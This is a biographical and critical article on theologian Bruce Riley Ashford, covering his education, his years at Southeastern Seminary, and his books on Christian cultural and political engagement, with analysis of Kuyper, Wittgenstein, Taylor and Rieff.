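# Bruce Riley Ashford: career and books

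## Education and first years at Southeastern, to 2012

Bruce Riley Ashford is an American Baptist theologian who writes about how Christians should take part in culture and politics. He taught at Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary in Wake Forest, North Carolina, from 2003 to 2020 and was its provost for eight of those years. He also became a senior fellow of the Kirby Laing Centre for Public Theology in Cambridge, England.

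Southeastern is one of six seminaries owned by the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves and choose their own pastors, but they pool money for missions and for the schools that train their ministers. Each seminary's board of trustees elects its senior officers. In October 2023, for instance, Southeastern's board elected a new vice president for undergraduate studies, according to Southeastern Seminary's *Seth Bible Announced as Dean of The College at Southeastern* (2023). The provost is the chief academic officer, ranking below the president and leading the faculty.

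Southeastern Seminary's stated purpose is to equip students to serve the church and fulfill the Great Commission (*Southeastern Magazine Spring 2023*, 2023). The Great Commission is Jesus's command, at the end of Matthew's Gospel, to make disciples of all nations. In much of his early work, Ashford tries to show that this command has consequences for art, scholarship and politics as well as preaching.

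### The ideas he took from Kuyper

Public theology addresses questions of common life, such as politics, education, work and the arts. Ashford's comes largely from neo-Calvinism, the tradition that Abraham Kuyper (1837–1920) began in the Netherlands. Kuyper was a pastor, journalist and author who became prime minister, and he set out his theology of culture in lectures at Princeton in 1898, as Christianity Today's *Until the Trumpet Blows* recounts. He held that Christ's rule extends to every part of life, so a chemist answers to Christ in the laboratory as much as in church.

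Comment's *Kuyper for Christians* shows why Kuyper attracts American evangelicals. Its author admired Catholic social teaching but was not drawn to Catholic theology, found the Protestant "social gospel" too liberal, and then discovered in Kuyper's lectures a social vision that rested on orthodox evangelical belief. Kuyper also gave Christians a reason to value what unbelievers make and to work beside them. He distinguished the special grace that saves the elect from a common grace that God gives to everybody, and Christianity Today says common grace makes his "culture-making witness" possible.

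In WORLD's *Listening In preview*, Ashford also draws on Kuyper to argue that whatever people treat as ultimate, whether money, sex, power or success, organizes the rest of their lives. Religion in this sense, he argues, cannot stay out of politics. The argument has some force against the idea that secular politics is neutral, but it depends on a very broad definition of "religion." Someone who uses the word only for worship and creeds could agree that everyone has ultimate commitments and still want churches to keep their distance from government.

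Kuyper looked to sphere sovereignty to prevent the church from ruling the state, or the state from ruling everything. On this view, family, church, state, science and other spheres each have their own God-given authority and limits. The state does not give the other spheres their authority, so it has no right to take it away. A government that dislikes a congregation's teaching may enforce the fire code in its building and prosecute a pastor who steals from the collection, because public safety and justice are the state's business, but it may not choose the next pastor or rewrite the creed. Kuyper founded the Free University in Amsterdam on the same principle, intending it to be free of church and state control.

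The hard cases are at the borders between spheres. Kuyper allowed the state to step in when spheres collide, or when the strong within a sphere abuse the weak, but somebody has to judge when that has happened. If parents refuse medical treatment for a sick child, the family's authority conflicts with the state's duty to protect the child. A court will probably decide, so the state, one of the two spheres in dispute, will set the boundary between them.

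The other idea that runs through Ashford's books is that the Bible tells one story of creation, fall, redemption and restoration. In an interview with Leadership Journal, *Reclaiming Your Week* (2015), he applied this story to culture. He said that God's command to the first humans to till the soil was in effect a command to make things out of the world, that the fall did not cancel it, and that the new heaven and earth will contain art, architecture and song. Based on the same story, he suggested that people ask what God designed their kind of work for, how sin has corrupted it, and how they might redirect it toward Christ. An investment banker might conclude that finance exists to put savings to productive use, that greed can lead bankers to deceive clients, and that honest advice begins to repair the damage. Ashford concedes that the answers are hard to find. But the questions at least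 separate an activity from its abuse, which matters in a tradition that has sometimes treated worldly occupations as second best.

### Campbell, Kazan and the return to Southeastern

Ashford grew up in Roseboro, North Carolina, and earned a degree in mass communications from the state's Campbell University in 1996. He then went straight to Southeastern for a Master of Divinity, the standard professional degree for ministers. The biographical note at B&H Publishing Group's *Bruce Riley Ashford* places his two years as a university instructor in "Central Asia" after that degree. His résumé, *Bruce Riley Ashford CV 2021* (2021), dates the degree to June 2000 and the teaching to 1998–2000, so he must have been at least formally enrolled while he taught. He taught in Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan, a largely Muslim republic within Russia. Ashford has also called the region Central Asian, though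 Kazan lies on the Volga, west of the Urals.

He gives the fullest account of those years in *3 Authors Who Changed My Life*, an excerpt adapted from one of his later books and published on Intersect, a website of Southeastern's Center for Faith and Culture. He was 24, had never been outside the United States, and took one suitcase of clothes and four of books. He had come to teach English and also to share his faith. Many of his students doubted that God existed, that life had meaning or that any moral rule was absolute. Ashford thought he saw the same loss of belief in the country's government, businesses, marriages and schools. Islam, Soviet communism and, more recently, global capitalism had all shaped daily life there, and he began to ask what a faithful Christian life would look like in such a place.

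Ashford found an answer in the books. He learned from Kuyper that Christ's lordship reaches every part of a culture. Francis Schaeffer, an American who ran a retreat for skeptics in the Swiss Alps with his wife Edith, persuaded him that a society's beliefs about Christ affect its economics and politics, and that Christians show Christ's lordship by loving people. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar at Oxford and Cambridge, was his example of a man who served Christ in a secular profession. He describes the discovery as probably the most profound spiritual awakening of his life apart from his conversion.

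He told this story many years later to introduce a book that makes the same argument. His diagnosis of Russia also deserves some caution, because economic ruin could account for much of the despair he met. He arrived in the year the Russian government defaulted on its debts, less than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Still, the story is believable as an account of what changed his own mind, and his work in the following decade mostly supports it.

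Back at Southeastern, he taught part-time in the undergraduate college from 2001 while working on his doctorate. He did the degree "under Paige Patterson, who eventually hired me," he said in Martin's *Faculty Q and A with Bruce Ashford* (2017). Patterson, the seminary's president until 2003, had been a leader of the conservative movement that took control of the Southern Baptist Convention from 1979 onward. In the same interview, Ashford named Kuyper and the nineteenth-century Baptist theologian J. L. Dagg among his role models. He borrowed Kuyper's account of public life but did not join his church, which baptizes infants.

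### Wittgenstein and the theologians

In December 2003 Ashford defended his dissertation, "Wittgenstein's Impact on Anglo-American Theology," a study of how English-speaking theologians had responded to the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who worked at Cambridge. He published a shorter version of its case studies as "Wittgenstein's Theologians" in the *Journal of the Evangelical Theological Society* in 2007. The dissertation relies mainly on two ideas from Wittgenstein's later writings.

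With the idea of the *language game*, Wittgenstein opposed the view that a word means the object it names. He asked readers to look at what people do with words, such as greet, curse, pray, give orders and tell jokes. When a builder shouts "Slab!" and an assistant brings one, the word works as an order, which nobody could learn by looking at the slab. Each such activity has a grammar, a sense of what counts as a proper move. Scholars dispute how strict this grammar is, and Ashford illustrates the looser reading with basketball, which has rules but none about how far a player extends an arm when shooting.

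The other idea is the *form of life*, the shared human practice that language games belong to. Wittgenstein thought that people know what they know from inside a way of living they share with others, rather than starting as isolated minds and then checking the world. In his view, they cannot step outside that way of living to see the world from a neutral standpoint.

This interests theologians because, if words get their sense from practice, "sanctification" cannot be explained to an outsider by swapping in a neutral philosophical term; the outsider has to see how Christians live. The American ethicist Stanley Hauerwas takes roughly that position, and Ashford counts him among the "Wittgensteinians," who adopt Wittgenstein's approach as a whole. The group also includes Brad Kallenberg, an evangelical who concludes that conversion is more like learning a language within a community than agreeing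 to a list of statements.

A larger and more varied group, the "Users," borrow particular tools from Wittgenstein. George Lindbeck of Yale treated doctrine as the grammar of a religion, hoping that divided churches could reconcile without giving up their teachings. Ashford does not consider Lindbeck a full Wittgensteinian, because Lindbeck built a high theory of religion and Wittgenstein wanted to cure people of such theorizing. Kevin Vanhoozer, an evangelical, agrees with Lindbeck that meaning lies in use, but he looks to the Bible's use of language rather than the present-day church's. The difference is important to evangelicals because, if the church's current practice determines what Scripture means, it is hard to see how Scripture could correct the church.

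Ashford counts Norman Geisler, a conservative evangelical, among the "Rejecters." Geisler feared that meaning would become mere convention, and argued that it is objective because it rests on the absolute mind of God. Ashford also includes David Tracy, a liberal Catholic who grounds theology in common human experience.

Ashford concludes that Wittgenstein's influence on English-speaking theology is "pervasive." His survey establishes that the influence crosses denominations and parties, from Thomists to Baptists. It is weaker evidence of how deep the influence goes, because Ashford counts theologians as evidence of Wittgenstein's impact whether they accept him, accept some of him or reject him. Tracy is the doubtful case, since Ashford admits that Tracy never explicitly rejects Wittgenstein and often cites him. Tim Labron, by contrast, wrote in a 2009 book that theology was not yet among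 the prominent disciplines Wittgenstein had influenced, though the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Wittgenstein and Theology*) found this hard to reconcile with the theologians Labron went on to discuss. Nicholson (1996), in *Abusing Wittgenstein*, had already complained that theologians were misusing the idea of language games. If that is right, some of the borrowing Ashford catalogued spread Wittgenstein's vocabulary more than his ideas.

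Ashford does not state his own position in the article, which ends by asking theologians to take care whether they adopt Wittgenstein or reject him. He later published an "evangelical appropriation" of Hans Frei, another of the Users, and that title suggests sympathy with them. The dissertation also has something in common with his reading in Kazan, since Wittgenstein tied belief to practice and Kuyper extended it to life outside church. Ashford does not make this connection in the article, but a reader of both men could easily conclude that Christianity has to show itself in how people live together.

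### Teaching, the deanship and the book on mission

Southeastern hired Ashford to a regular post in 2003, as assistant professor of philosophy and the history of ideas. The following year he and David Nelson, a theologian on the same faculty, won one of four $5,000 awards from Yale Divinity School's Center for Faith and Culture. The award was for a course they had designed to help pastors prepare their congregations to live wisely in contemporary American culture. Within a year or so of finishing his doctorate, Ashford was thus working on the question he had brought back from Russia, now in an American setting.

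In 2005 he became director of the seminary's Lewis A. Drummond Center for Great Commission Studies, and his teaching title changed to philosophy and intercultural studies. According to his CV, he spoke on religion and the public square at a Romanian university in October 2007, and on Islam, Christianity and natural law in Yerevan, Armenia, a year later.

President Daniel Akin, Patterson's successor, then chose him to run the undergraduate college from January 1, 2009. The college, founded in 1994, had nearly 500 students and had just changed its name and added emphases in pastoral ministry and missions. In the announcement, Hall's *Southeastern announces new undergraduate dean* (2008), Ashford promised a "Great Commission college" whose students would study the arts, the sciences and the public square along with theology, because the gospel's relevance "extends to every intellectual and social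 endeavor of mankind." This is Kuyper's claim in Baptist terms, and Ashford made it years before the books that made him known for it. It also suited the job, since a college that teaches liberal arts to future missionaries needs to explain why they should read philosophy or history. In 2010 he became associate professor of theology and culture.

Ashford's main book of these years was *The Theology and Practice of Mission* (2011), which he edited for B&H Academic, a Southern Baptist publisher. The title reflects his view that theology and the practice of mission belong together. He had argued for this a year earlier in a chapter called "Theologically-Driven Missiology" (missiology is the study of missions). He told Martin that he also taught systematic theology this way, tracing mission through each of eight major doctrines.

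Ashford summarizes his claim about mission and culture in a later Intersect article, *What International Missions Taught Me about Christianity and Culture*. He argues that evangelicals have thought hard about the gospel and the church but much less about culture, although missionaries always work where the three meet. He writes that a missionary's theology of culture makes "the difference between genuine gospel mission and cultural imperialism." His reasoning seems to be that people who have never examined their own culture will mistake its habits for part of the gospel and export both. He holds that every society, including the missionary's own, mixes good with what sin has distorted, so none can serve as the model for the rest.

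That does restrain the missionary, though probably only in part. Ashford also expects the gospel to transform each culture it enters, and somebody must decide which customs need transforming. A newcomer from North Carolina will judge them by North Carolina's assumptions, however good the theology. Local Christians are better placed to notice when a supposed demand of the gospel is only a foreign custom, so a theology of culture would need to give them a large part in deciding what should change.

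In January 2012 Ashford published an article in the journal *TheoEcology* that applied the biblical storyline to care for the natural environment. He remained dean of the college until that November, when he became provost.

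## Provost and writer on culture and politics, 2012 to 2016

Southeastern's trustees elected Ashford provost at their October 15–16, 2012, meeting, the Biblical Recorder reported in *SEBTS projects growth, adds new staff* (2012). He held the post until July 2020. When he was elected, enrollment had just reached a record of nearly 3,000, and Akin thought it could approach 5,000 by 2017. To prepare for that growth, the trustees also appointed new deans for the graduate school and the college. The seminary was working with nearly 150 churches to train students on church premises.

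Southern Baptists were arguing at the time about Calvinism, chiefly the doctrine that God chose in advance whom he would save. Some critics accused Southeastern of a "Calvinist agenda." Akin told the same meeting that a Calvinistic school would be built "over my dead body." Having Ashford, an admirer of Kuyper, as chief academic officer was compatible with that statement, since a Baptist can accept Kuyper's account of culture without sharing his view of predestination.

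Ashford told Martin that besides supporting the faculty as provost, he continued to teach theology and was an elder at The Summit Church in Raleigh-Durham. His reputation outside the seminary came from his writing.

### The ERLC and the marriage declaration

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. On August 11, 2014, its president, Russell Moore, relaunched its Research Institute, with Ashford among the research fellows. The ERLC (2014) expected the fellows to produce materials that would help Southern Baptists and their churches with ethical and cultural questions. Allen (2014), in *SBC public policy arm launches think tank*, listed 12 senior fellows and 58 others, and Whitfield (2017), in *Southeastern professors and student appointed as ERLC research fellows*, named six of Ashford's faculty colleagues and a student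 among them. The fellowship seems more like an advisory role than a second job. Ashford still held it around 2016, when Point of View's *Bruce Ashford* also credited him with articles for Fox News, *The Washington Times* and the religious magazine *First Things*.

On June 26, 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. The ERLC assembled more than 100 evangelical leaders to dissent, and Christianity Today published their declaration, *Here We Stand* (2015), the same day. Ashford signed as provost of Southeastern. The signatories affirmed that marriage is the union of one man and one woman and that no human institution may redefine it, but admitted that evangelicals had often failed to live up to this ideal. They promised to respect the government while working democratically to "rebuild a culture of marriage," and to treat LGBT people with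 dignity, as people made in the image of God. They also insisted that the government not force religious institutions to act against their beliefs about marriage.

The declaration's line "The state did not create the family" is close to Kuyper's sphere sovereignty. But that principle cannot settle the dispute, because it requires a government to respect marriage without defining what marriage is. Under any marriage law, including the one the signatories wanted back, the state decides which couples count as married. The signatories took their definition from Genesis and the words of Jesus. They offered citizens who do not accept the Bible's authority little more than an appeal to history and the practice of other civilizations.

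### *Every Square Inch*

Ashford's *Every Square Inch: An Introduction to Cultural Engagement for Christians* also came out in 2015. The title alludes to Kuyper's best-known saying, that there is not a square inch of human existence over which Christ does not cry "Mine!" The book is short and written for lay readers, with about 130 pages of content according to Ethics and Culture's *Every Square Inch Belongs to God*. Ashford compares several views of culture, builds his own from the biblical storyline, and profiles six Christians who took part in public life, from Augustine to the writer Dorothy Sayers. He then discusses the arts, the sciences, politics, economics and education.

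In an interview with Patheos, Ashford said he wanted readers to avoid both "cultural anorexia," or withdrawal from the surrounding culture, and "cultural gluttony," or accepting it uncritically. He thinks a disagreement about nature (the created world, including human culture) and grace (God's saving work) underlies these habits. He described four views of how the two relate in The Gospel Coalition's *An Interview with Bruce Ashford on Christian Cultural Engagement*. He applied much the same scheme to schooling in a lecture that Religion & Liberty Online summarized in *Toward Cultural Renewal*.

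Ashford describes four views of how grace relates to nature. In the first, grace stands above nature. He associates this view with some followers of Thomas Aquinas, who, he says, think reason and natural law can handle most cultural work and salvation adds something higher. He calls the result in schools "bottom-floor education." In the second, which he finds among some Anabaptists and Pietists, grace is against nature because the fall corrupted the world so deeply that Christians should live apart from it. In the third, which he associates with Luther and some Reformed evangelicals, grace runs alongside nature and each realm has its own integrity, so a pastor and a schoolteacher both serve God but in separate offices. Ashford defends the fourth view, that grace renews nature, and credits it to Kuyper and his fellow Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck.

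Ashford argues for it from the biblical storyline, in which God tells people to make culture and in the end renews the world instead of discarding it. The important step is his claim that sin cannot make bad what God made good, but can only turn it toward the wrong ends. In his terms, the world after the fall is still good in its structure but bad in its direction. If he is right, Christians have no reason to abandon politics or painting, and have good reason to try to redirect them toward Christ.

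The argument is strongest against withdrawal. If music is a good thing that people misuse, the remedy for bad music is better music. The argument is weaker against the Thomists, since Aquinas himself taught that grace perfects nature, which is not far from Ashford's own view. Structure can also be hard to tell from direction. Most Christians would say that work belongs to the structure of creation and that slavery is a corruption of it. But for centuries many Christians who read the same Bible took slavery to be part of the proper order of society. The distinction is useful once people agree on what God designed, but many of their arguments about culture are about that question.

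Ashford applies the method to science in one chapter, starting from the old image of two books, Scripture and nature. He reasons that because God is the author of both and does not err, the two cannot truly contradict each other. When a scientific finding seems to conflict with the Bible, somebody has misread one of them. A Christian geologist can therefore study rocks without fearing that they will refute Genesis, and a pastor need not treat geology as an enemy.

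This gives both of them grounds for patience but does not show which reading to revise. A geologist who concludes that the earth is billions of years old and a pastor who reads Genesis as describing six ordinary days could each accept the argument and think the other had made the mistake.

The interviewer in The Gospel Coalition's *Bruce Ashford on the Gospel and Every Square Inch* agreed with the chapter but thought it was missing the death and resurrection of Jesus, and he asked how Ashford reconciled such supernatural claims with science. Ashford replied that the chapter was about method, for which creation and revelation were the right doctrines, and that both are supernatural too. That is a fair defense of a short chapter. Still, because the resurrection is a claim that a dead man lived again on a particular day, it is harder to reconcile with science than the orderliness of nature,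 which many atheist scientists accept.

### *One Nation Under God*

Ashford wrote his other book of 2015, *One Nation Under God: A Christian Hope for American Politics*, with Chris Pappalardo, lead researcher and writer at The Summit Church. Pappalardo told Baptist Press that they had in mind both Christians who treat politics as everything and Christians so cynical about it that they treat it as nothing. The first six chapters develop a general approach to politics, and the rest apply it to seven issues, including abortion, race, immigration and war.

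*One Nation Under God* uses *Blinded by Might*, a critique of the religious right by the columnist Cal Thomas and the pastor Ed Dobson, as its example of excessive withdrawal. Thomas was the banquet speaker at the 2012 meeting where Ashford became provost, and he said there that legislating morality would not bring true change. A libertarian blogger's *review of "One Nation Under God"* (2016) calls the book's reading of Thomas and Dobson understandable but wrong. The reviewer says the two men were attacking the religious right's methods and had little to say about what should replace them.

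Ashford and Pappalardo apply the idea that grace renews nature to government. *Grace renews nature (even in politics)*, published by Religion & Liberty Online, quotes them as saying that grace makes the natural realm "even better than it was before the fall." This applies to politics only if politics is part of nature and not merely a remedy for sin. Ashford defended that premise on the Beeson Podcast's *Episode 351 Bruce Ashford* (2017), saying that even sinless people would have to agree on which side of the road to drive on and who should bring the pumpkin pie to the fall festival.

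The example shows that a sinless society would need rules, but not that it would need police, prisons or an army, and force is a large part of what distinguishes a state from other groups that make rules. Kuyper, from whom Ashford learned, said in his Princeton lectures that without sin there would have been no magistrates. Ashford is more hopeful about government here than Kuyper was, but the book's case for taking part in politics does not really depend on this, since Christians who think God gave the state only to restrain evil can still want it to do that well.

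In the Center for Faith and Culture's *Bruce Ashford gospel helps transcend political partisanship*, Ashford said that "church and state should be separate, but religion and politics should not." The first half again applies sphere sovereignty, under which neither the institutional church nor the government should control the other. But Kuyper also thought of the church as an organism, meaning its members at work through the week. The church in this second sense belongs in politics, because a Christian legislator may draw on Christian teaching as freely as a colleague draws on any other philosophy.

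In the same interview, Ashford argued that taking part in politics is a duty. In Romans 13, Paul tells Christians to submit to the authorities, and Ashford said that in a democratic republic this includes voting and speaking up. The argument from Romans is weak, since American law does not require citizens to vote. His appeal to love of neighbor is stronger, because people who can help prevent an injustice without giving up much ordinarily ought to do so.

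Ashford applied the distinction to the Syrian refugee crisis. He told Baptist Press that Christians have a responsibility to the homeless and vulnerable and another to protect their own community and nation. He advised churches not to make pronouncements on refugee policy. Individual Christians, he said, should argue for whatever policy they think balances the two duties, and once refugees arrive, churches and their members should serve them "both in word and in deed." This division of labor is sensible, since a congregation has no special knowledge of how to screen refugees but can help them with practical needs such as furniture.

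It is harder to reconcile with the marriage declaration, which Ashford had signed at the request of a denominational agency, using his title at a denominational seminary. He could answer that the Bible directly addresses marriage but not refugee quotas. In that case, the rule is that churches should speak where Scripture is clear, and Christians will disagree about where it is clear.

The authors recommend moving between "thick" and "thin" language in public arguments. The Aquila Report's *One Nation Under God* explains thick reasoning as reasoning from Scripture and Christian conviction, and thin reasoning as an attempt to persuade people who accept neither. Their model is Augustine, who used his knowledge of both the Bible and pagan literature to answer Rome's pagans in *The City of God*. Trube (2016), in *Book Review*, adds that thin arguments depend on shared language and common ground.

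The chapter on the environment, a subject Ashford had written about in 2012, follows this approach throughout. The Gospel Coalition's *Why the People of God Belong in the Public Square* outlines the argument. The authors reason that God cares about his creation and glorifies himself through it, and that Christians cannot treat the material world as disposable because he will restore it. They reject "sloppy theology" that excuses Christians from looking after it, and warn against both dismissing real ecological problems and taking legitimate concern in a wrong direction. They conclude that Christians should practice responsible ecology, and offer Francis Schaeffer as an example of someone who did so for the long term and showed unbelievers that Christian theology could help.

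Trube was struck to find this in a book from a conservative Baptist press, and noted that the authors refuse to deny climate change. The conclusion challenged many of their readers, but it is very general. A reader who accepts the whole argument still does not know whether to support a carbon tax, nuclear power or neither, because that depends on costs and consequences the theology does not cover. Arbo found the chapters on ecology and the economy in *One Nation Under God* "somewhat oversimplified."

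Other reviewers had similar complaints about the economics. Brown (2016), in *Is there hope for American politics?*, liked the book but objected that it promotes capitalism and hardly mentions socialism, at a time when many young voters were drawn to a socialist candidate for president. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer thought the authors dismissed redistribution so quickly that Democrats might take offense. These criticisms are fair because the authors want Christians to persuade people who disagree with them, but a longer chapter could have answered most of the objections.

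### The two-kingdoms objection

A more basic objection is that Christians have no calling to transform culture. Its best-known defender is David VanDrunen, a theologian at Westminster Seminary California. In *The Two Kingdoms and Reformed Christianity*, he argues that much of the Reformed world has lost sight of an older way of thinking about Christianity and culture. In his view, God rules everything as two kingdoms. One includes all human beings and rests on God's covenant with Noah after the flood, in which he promised to preserve the world. Government, trade and science belong to this kingdom, and believers share them with everyone else. The other is the kingdom of redemption, whose members are God's people.

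On this account, a Christian plumber should do honest work and love her customers, but she is not redeeming plumbing. God preserves the common kingdom for a time but does not save it. Its defenders worry that Christians who expect to transform society will give the church a political program it has no authority to announce. *Transformationalism and Foreign Policy*, a post on the two-kingdoms blog Old Life, contrasts talk of cultural engagement with Paul's instructions not to conform to this world and to think about "things above."

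*The Resurgence of Two Kingdoms Doctrine*, a survey of VanDrunen, Michael Horton and D. G. Hart, treats them as part of a wider revival of two-kingdoms thinking. VanDrunen and his allies are writing against the neo-Calvinist tradition at large, not against Ashford, but their objection applies to his books, and he anticipates much of it. He told The Gospel Coalition that the ultimate goal is not transformation but to glorify Christ "through witness and obedience." In *One Nation Under God*, he and Pappalardo write that any change Christians bring about will be "neither comprehensive nor enduring." Ashford sees good political work as a preview of Christ's kingdom, and on the Beeson Podcast he compared it to a movie trailer, which shows people a few good scenes so that they will want to see the film.

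This answers the charge of utopianism and brings him closer to VanDrunen than their labels suggest. Both want Christians to do good work in public life, and neither expects that work to bring in the kingdom. But they disagree about whether redemption changes what that work is. Ashford holds that Christ is reclaiming politics along with everything else, so there is a distinctively Christian way to practice it, while VanDrunen places politics in the order that God sustains for believers and unbelievers alike.

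Ashford's concession also creates a difficulty for him. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, who was otherwise enthusiastic, noticed that the book urges Christians into politics because God will restore creation, but repeatedly says that the results of their efforts will not last. He wanted a fuller account of what carries over into the world to come. Perhaps music and justice will survive, though no particular song or law does. That would be consistent, but it leaves the Christian legislator doing temporary work for her neighbors' good, which is roughly how VanDrunen would see her role. And when she argues for a bill in Ashford's "thin" language, relying on what believers and unbelievers both accept, VanDrunen would have little reason to ask her to argue differently.

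## Essays on secular society, Letters to an American Christian and The Gospel of Our King, 2017 to 2019

Ashford's advice to argue in "thin" language assumes that believers and unbelievers still have common ground to argue from. In two essays for Themelios, an evangelical journal for theological students and pastors, he considered how much of that ground remains in the modern West. The first, on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, appeared in 2017 in the journal and as a chapter in a book about Taylor. The second, on the American sociologist Philip Rieff, followed in 2018. Ashford then used ideas from both essays in two books for general readers.

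### Taylor and the secular age

In *A Secular Age* (2007), Taylor asks how Western societies moved from taking God for granted to treating belief as one option among many. He distinguishes three meanings of "secular," which *Sanctifying Us Everywhere* (2008) lists as the secularization of politics, a decline in religious practice, and a change in the conditions of belief. The third is his main subject. A town could have full churches and still be secular in this sense if all the churchgoers know sensible neighbors who believe something else.

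Ashford borrows several of Taylor's terms. The "immanent frame" is a way of making sense of life without reference to anything beyond the natural world. People are "fragilized" when living close to many rival beliefs makes them less sure of their own. They are "cross-pressured" when they feel pulled between a disenchanted world and the suspicion that there is something more. Both believers and unbelievers experience this doubt.

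In *Tayloring Christian Politics in Our Secular Age*, Ashford at one point goes further and calls belief in God "an implausible and unimaginable" option. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account, since people who could not imagine God would hardly feel haunted by him. It also exaggerates how secular the United States is, since most people there say they believe in God. Ashford's practical advice depends only on the milder claim that his neighbors are unsure of themselves and might listen.

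The advice begins with worship. Taylor, following Wittgenstein, argues that reasons eventually run out and that understanding finally rests on what people do together. Ashford cites his own survey of theologians influenced by Wittgenstein here, so by 2017 he had connected his early academic work with his public theology. If argument alone cannot make Christianity believable, people need to see a community that lives by it. Ashford considers a church's weekly gathering political because a congregation that confesses Jesus as Lord denies that title to any political ruler. Worship also forms the habits that members need in public life during the week.

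For the rest of the week, Ashford tells Christians to hold their party loyalties tentatively, to work on behalf of the poor and marginalized, and not to answer mockery with mockery. He thinks American evangelicals have reduced culture to politics, and politics to the next election. He wants them to work patiently in families, art, science, business and education as well. He takes two early Christian symbols from the writer Os Guinness: the closed fist, for defending the faith against attack, and the open hand, for persuading with imagination and sympathy. He says Christians must recover the art of persuasion.

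He also argues that secular societies care more and more about moral rules but are less and less able to justify them, because they have no source of morality outside themselves. This overlooks Kantians and utilitarians, who defend moral rules without appealing to God and do not think each person authorizes his own. A Christian legislator has a similar difficulty, because an atheist colleague will not accept God's forbidding something as a reason. Ashford gives her better guidance on how to behave toward this colleague than on what to say to him.

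Taylor's framework has Christian critics. Stanley Hauerwas and Romand Coles admire much of Taylor's book but object that its contrast between immanence and transcendence lacks "Christological discipline," according to The Immanent Frame's *Taylor's Constantinianism* (2010). They mean that beliefs about Jesus in particular do not shape the contrast enough. This objection largely does not apply to Ashford, since he wants the church to proclaim Christ as king rather than some general transcendence.

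But he also wants the church to bring back "strong forms of sacral authority," though he quotes the missionary Lesslie Newbigin against any attempt to restore Christendom, the old alliance of church and society. He says the gospel should prevail "appropriately" on public life. Presumably sphere sovereignty sets the limit, but he does not say in the essay what would be inappropriate.

### Rieff's deathworks

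Rieff (1922–2006), who was not a Christian, made his name with studies of Sigmund Freud. Ashford writes in *A Theological Sickness unto Death* that Rieff thought Freud's work on neurosis was really about the loss of divine authority. Freud saw neuroses multiplying as belief in God faded, and tried to cure his patients by teaching them to accept the loss. Rieff believed that this therapeutic outlook had spread to the whole culture. He considered it a more radical revolution than communism, because Marxists still believed in authority and a moral code.

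In *My Life among the Deathworks* (2006), Rieff divides Western history into three cultural "worlds." The pagan world centered on fate and kept order through taboos. In the monotheistic world that followed, people lived by faith and obeyed the commands of a God who revealed himself. People in the present world are the first to try to keep a social order with no sacred order beneath it. Rieff calls this world's typical products "deathworks," meaning works that attack the culture they came from. He found them in Freud, James Joyce, Picasso and the photographer Robert Mapplethorpe. He expected the attempt to fail and hoped for a fourth world that would recover sacred order without going back to Christendom.

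Ashford accepts most of Rieff's diagnosis. But Rieff's confidence about the outcome is hard to support, because if no society has tried this before, no earlier case shows that it must fail. Several of the least religious countries, such as Denmark, are orderly and prosperous. Rieff could reply that they still rely on inherited habits and that the decline will take generations, but that would make his prediction very hard to test.

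Ashford thinks Rieff is less helpful on what a healthy culture is and how to recover one. He uses Kuyper's sphere sovereignty to explain what a healthy culture is. Rieff expected some "people" to rebuild sacred order but did not sufficiently identify them. Ashford says they are the church, and that a hope like Rieff's will end in disappointment without the resurrection of Christ.

Ashford's main example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a constitutional right to abortion and was overturned in 2022. Rieff wrote mostly about artists and intellectuals, but Ashford extends the idea of a deathwork to judges. He argues that God instituted government to do justice to everyone in its care, and that the Court corrupted this purpose by legalizing lethal violence against the unborn. He concludes that Christians must work to change the law.

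The conclusion follows if the unborn have the same claim to justice as everyone else, but the two sides disagree about that, and calling the decision a deathwork does not help to settle it. Ashford also says the majority treated the unborn as the mother's movable property. The Court did hold that they were not "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment, but it also recognized a state interest in protecting potential life and let states prohibit most abortions once a fetus could survive outside the womb. That rule fits poorly with the comparison to property, because owners do not usually lose their rights over property as it grows.

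### *Letters to an American Christian*

B&H Books published *Letters to an American Christian* on June 1, 2018, according to The Christian Post's *Letters to an American Christian Author*. The book contains 26 short letters to an invented student named Christian, a recent convert from a conservative family who is studying political science and journalism at a left-leaning university. Seven letters give a general view of politics, sixteen cover disputed issues, and three discuss how Christians can hope for and contribute to a better politics. In Green Room Blog's *Book Review and Interview* (2018), Ashford said the 2016 election had felt like "a combination of a war, a carnival, and a Hollywood movie." He wanted to give Christians solid advice in a book they could read at the beach.

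In one of the early letters, Ashford considers whether politics is a necessary evil or a positive good. He again answers that it is good, a God-given activity that sin has twisted. He had defended this view in a footnote to the Rieff essay, quoting Kuyper's prediction that a sinless world would have become "one organic world-empire, with God as its King." He conceded that its government would not have needed the sword. This partly answers the objection to his pumpkin-pie example, though much of what actual states do still belongs to the world after the fall.

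Ashford therefore believes Christians have a duty to take part in politics and try to repair it. In a letter quoted by The Christian Post, he tells the student that the purpose is to persuade other voters and their representatives to support just and sensible policies. He says the church as an institution should form people who can argue with both truth and grace, and should not act as a party or a policy institute. He told the Green Room Blog that people with only truth become "political bullies and jerks" and those with only grace become "political wimps."

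Ashford advises the student not to give any ideology his full loyalty. He thinks liberalism, conservatism, nationalism and socialism each tend to make a god of one good thing, which for socialism is material equality. In the interview he argued that people who put equality above everything else will commit to heavy redistribution and control of the market, which stifles enterprise until everybody suffers.

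This argument works only against people who treat equality as ultimate. Someone might favor higher taxes on the rich because she thinks poor children need doctors, without making a god of equality. To answer her, Ashford would need evidence about how such taxes affect an economy. The interviewer had asked him for an example from his time in "Communist Russia" (he lived there years after communism ended), but he replied with the general argument.

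On immigration, Ashford tries to combine justice with mercy. According to the review on the blog Reading Acts, he thinks justice requires the government to have a clear policy that protects its citizens and to follow it, while mercy requires it to treat immigrants as people made in God's image. He therefore supports the "Dreamers," whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children. Their case is relatively easy because they did not choose to break the law, so sparing them conflicts little with justice. The case of an adult who knowingly crossed the border illegally to feed his family is harder, and appealing to both principles does not settle how much weight to give each.

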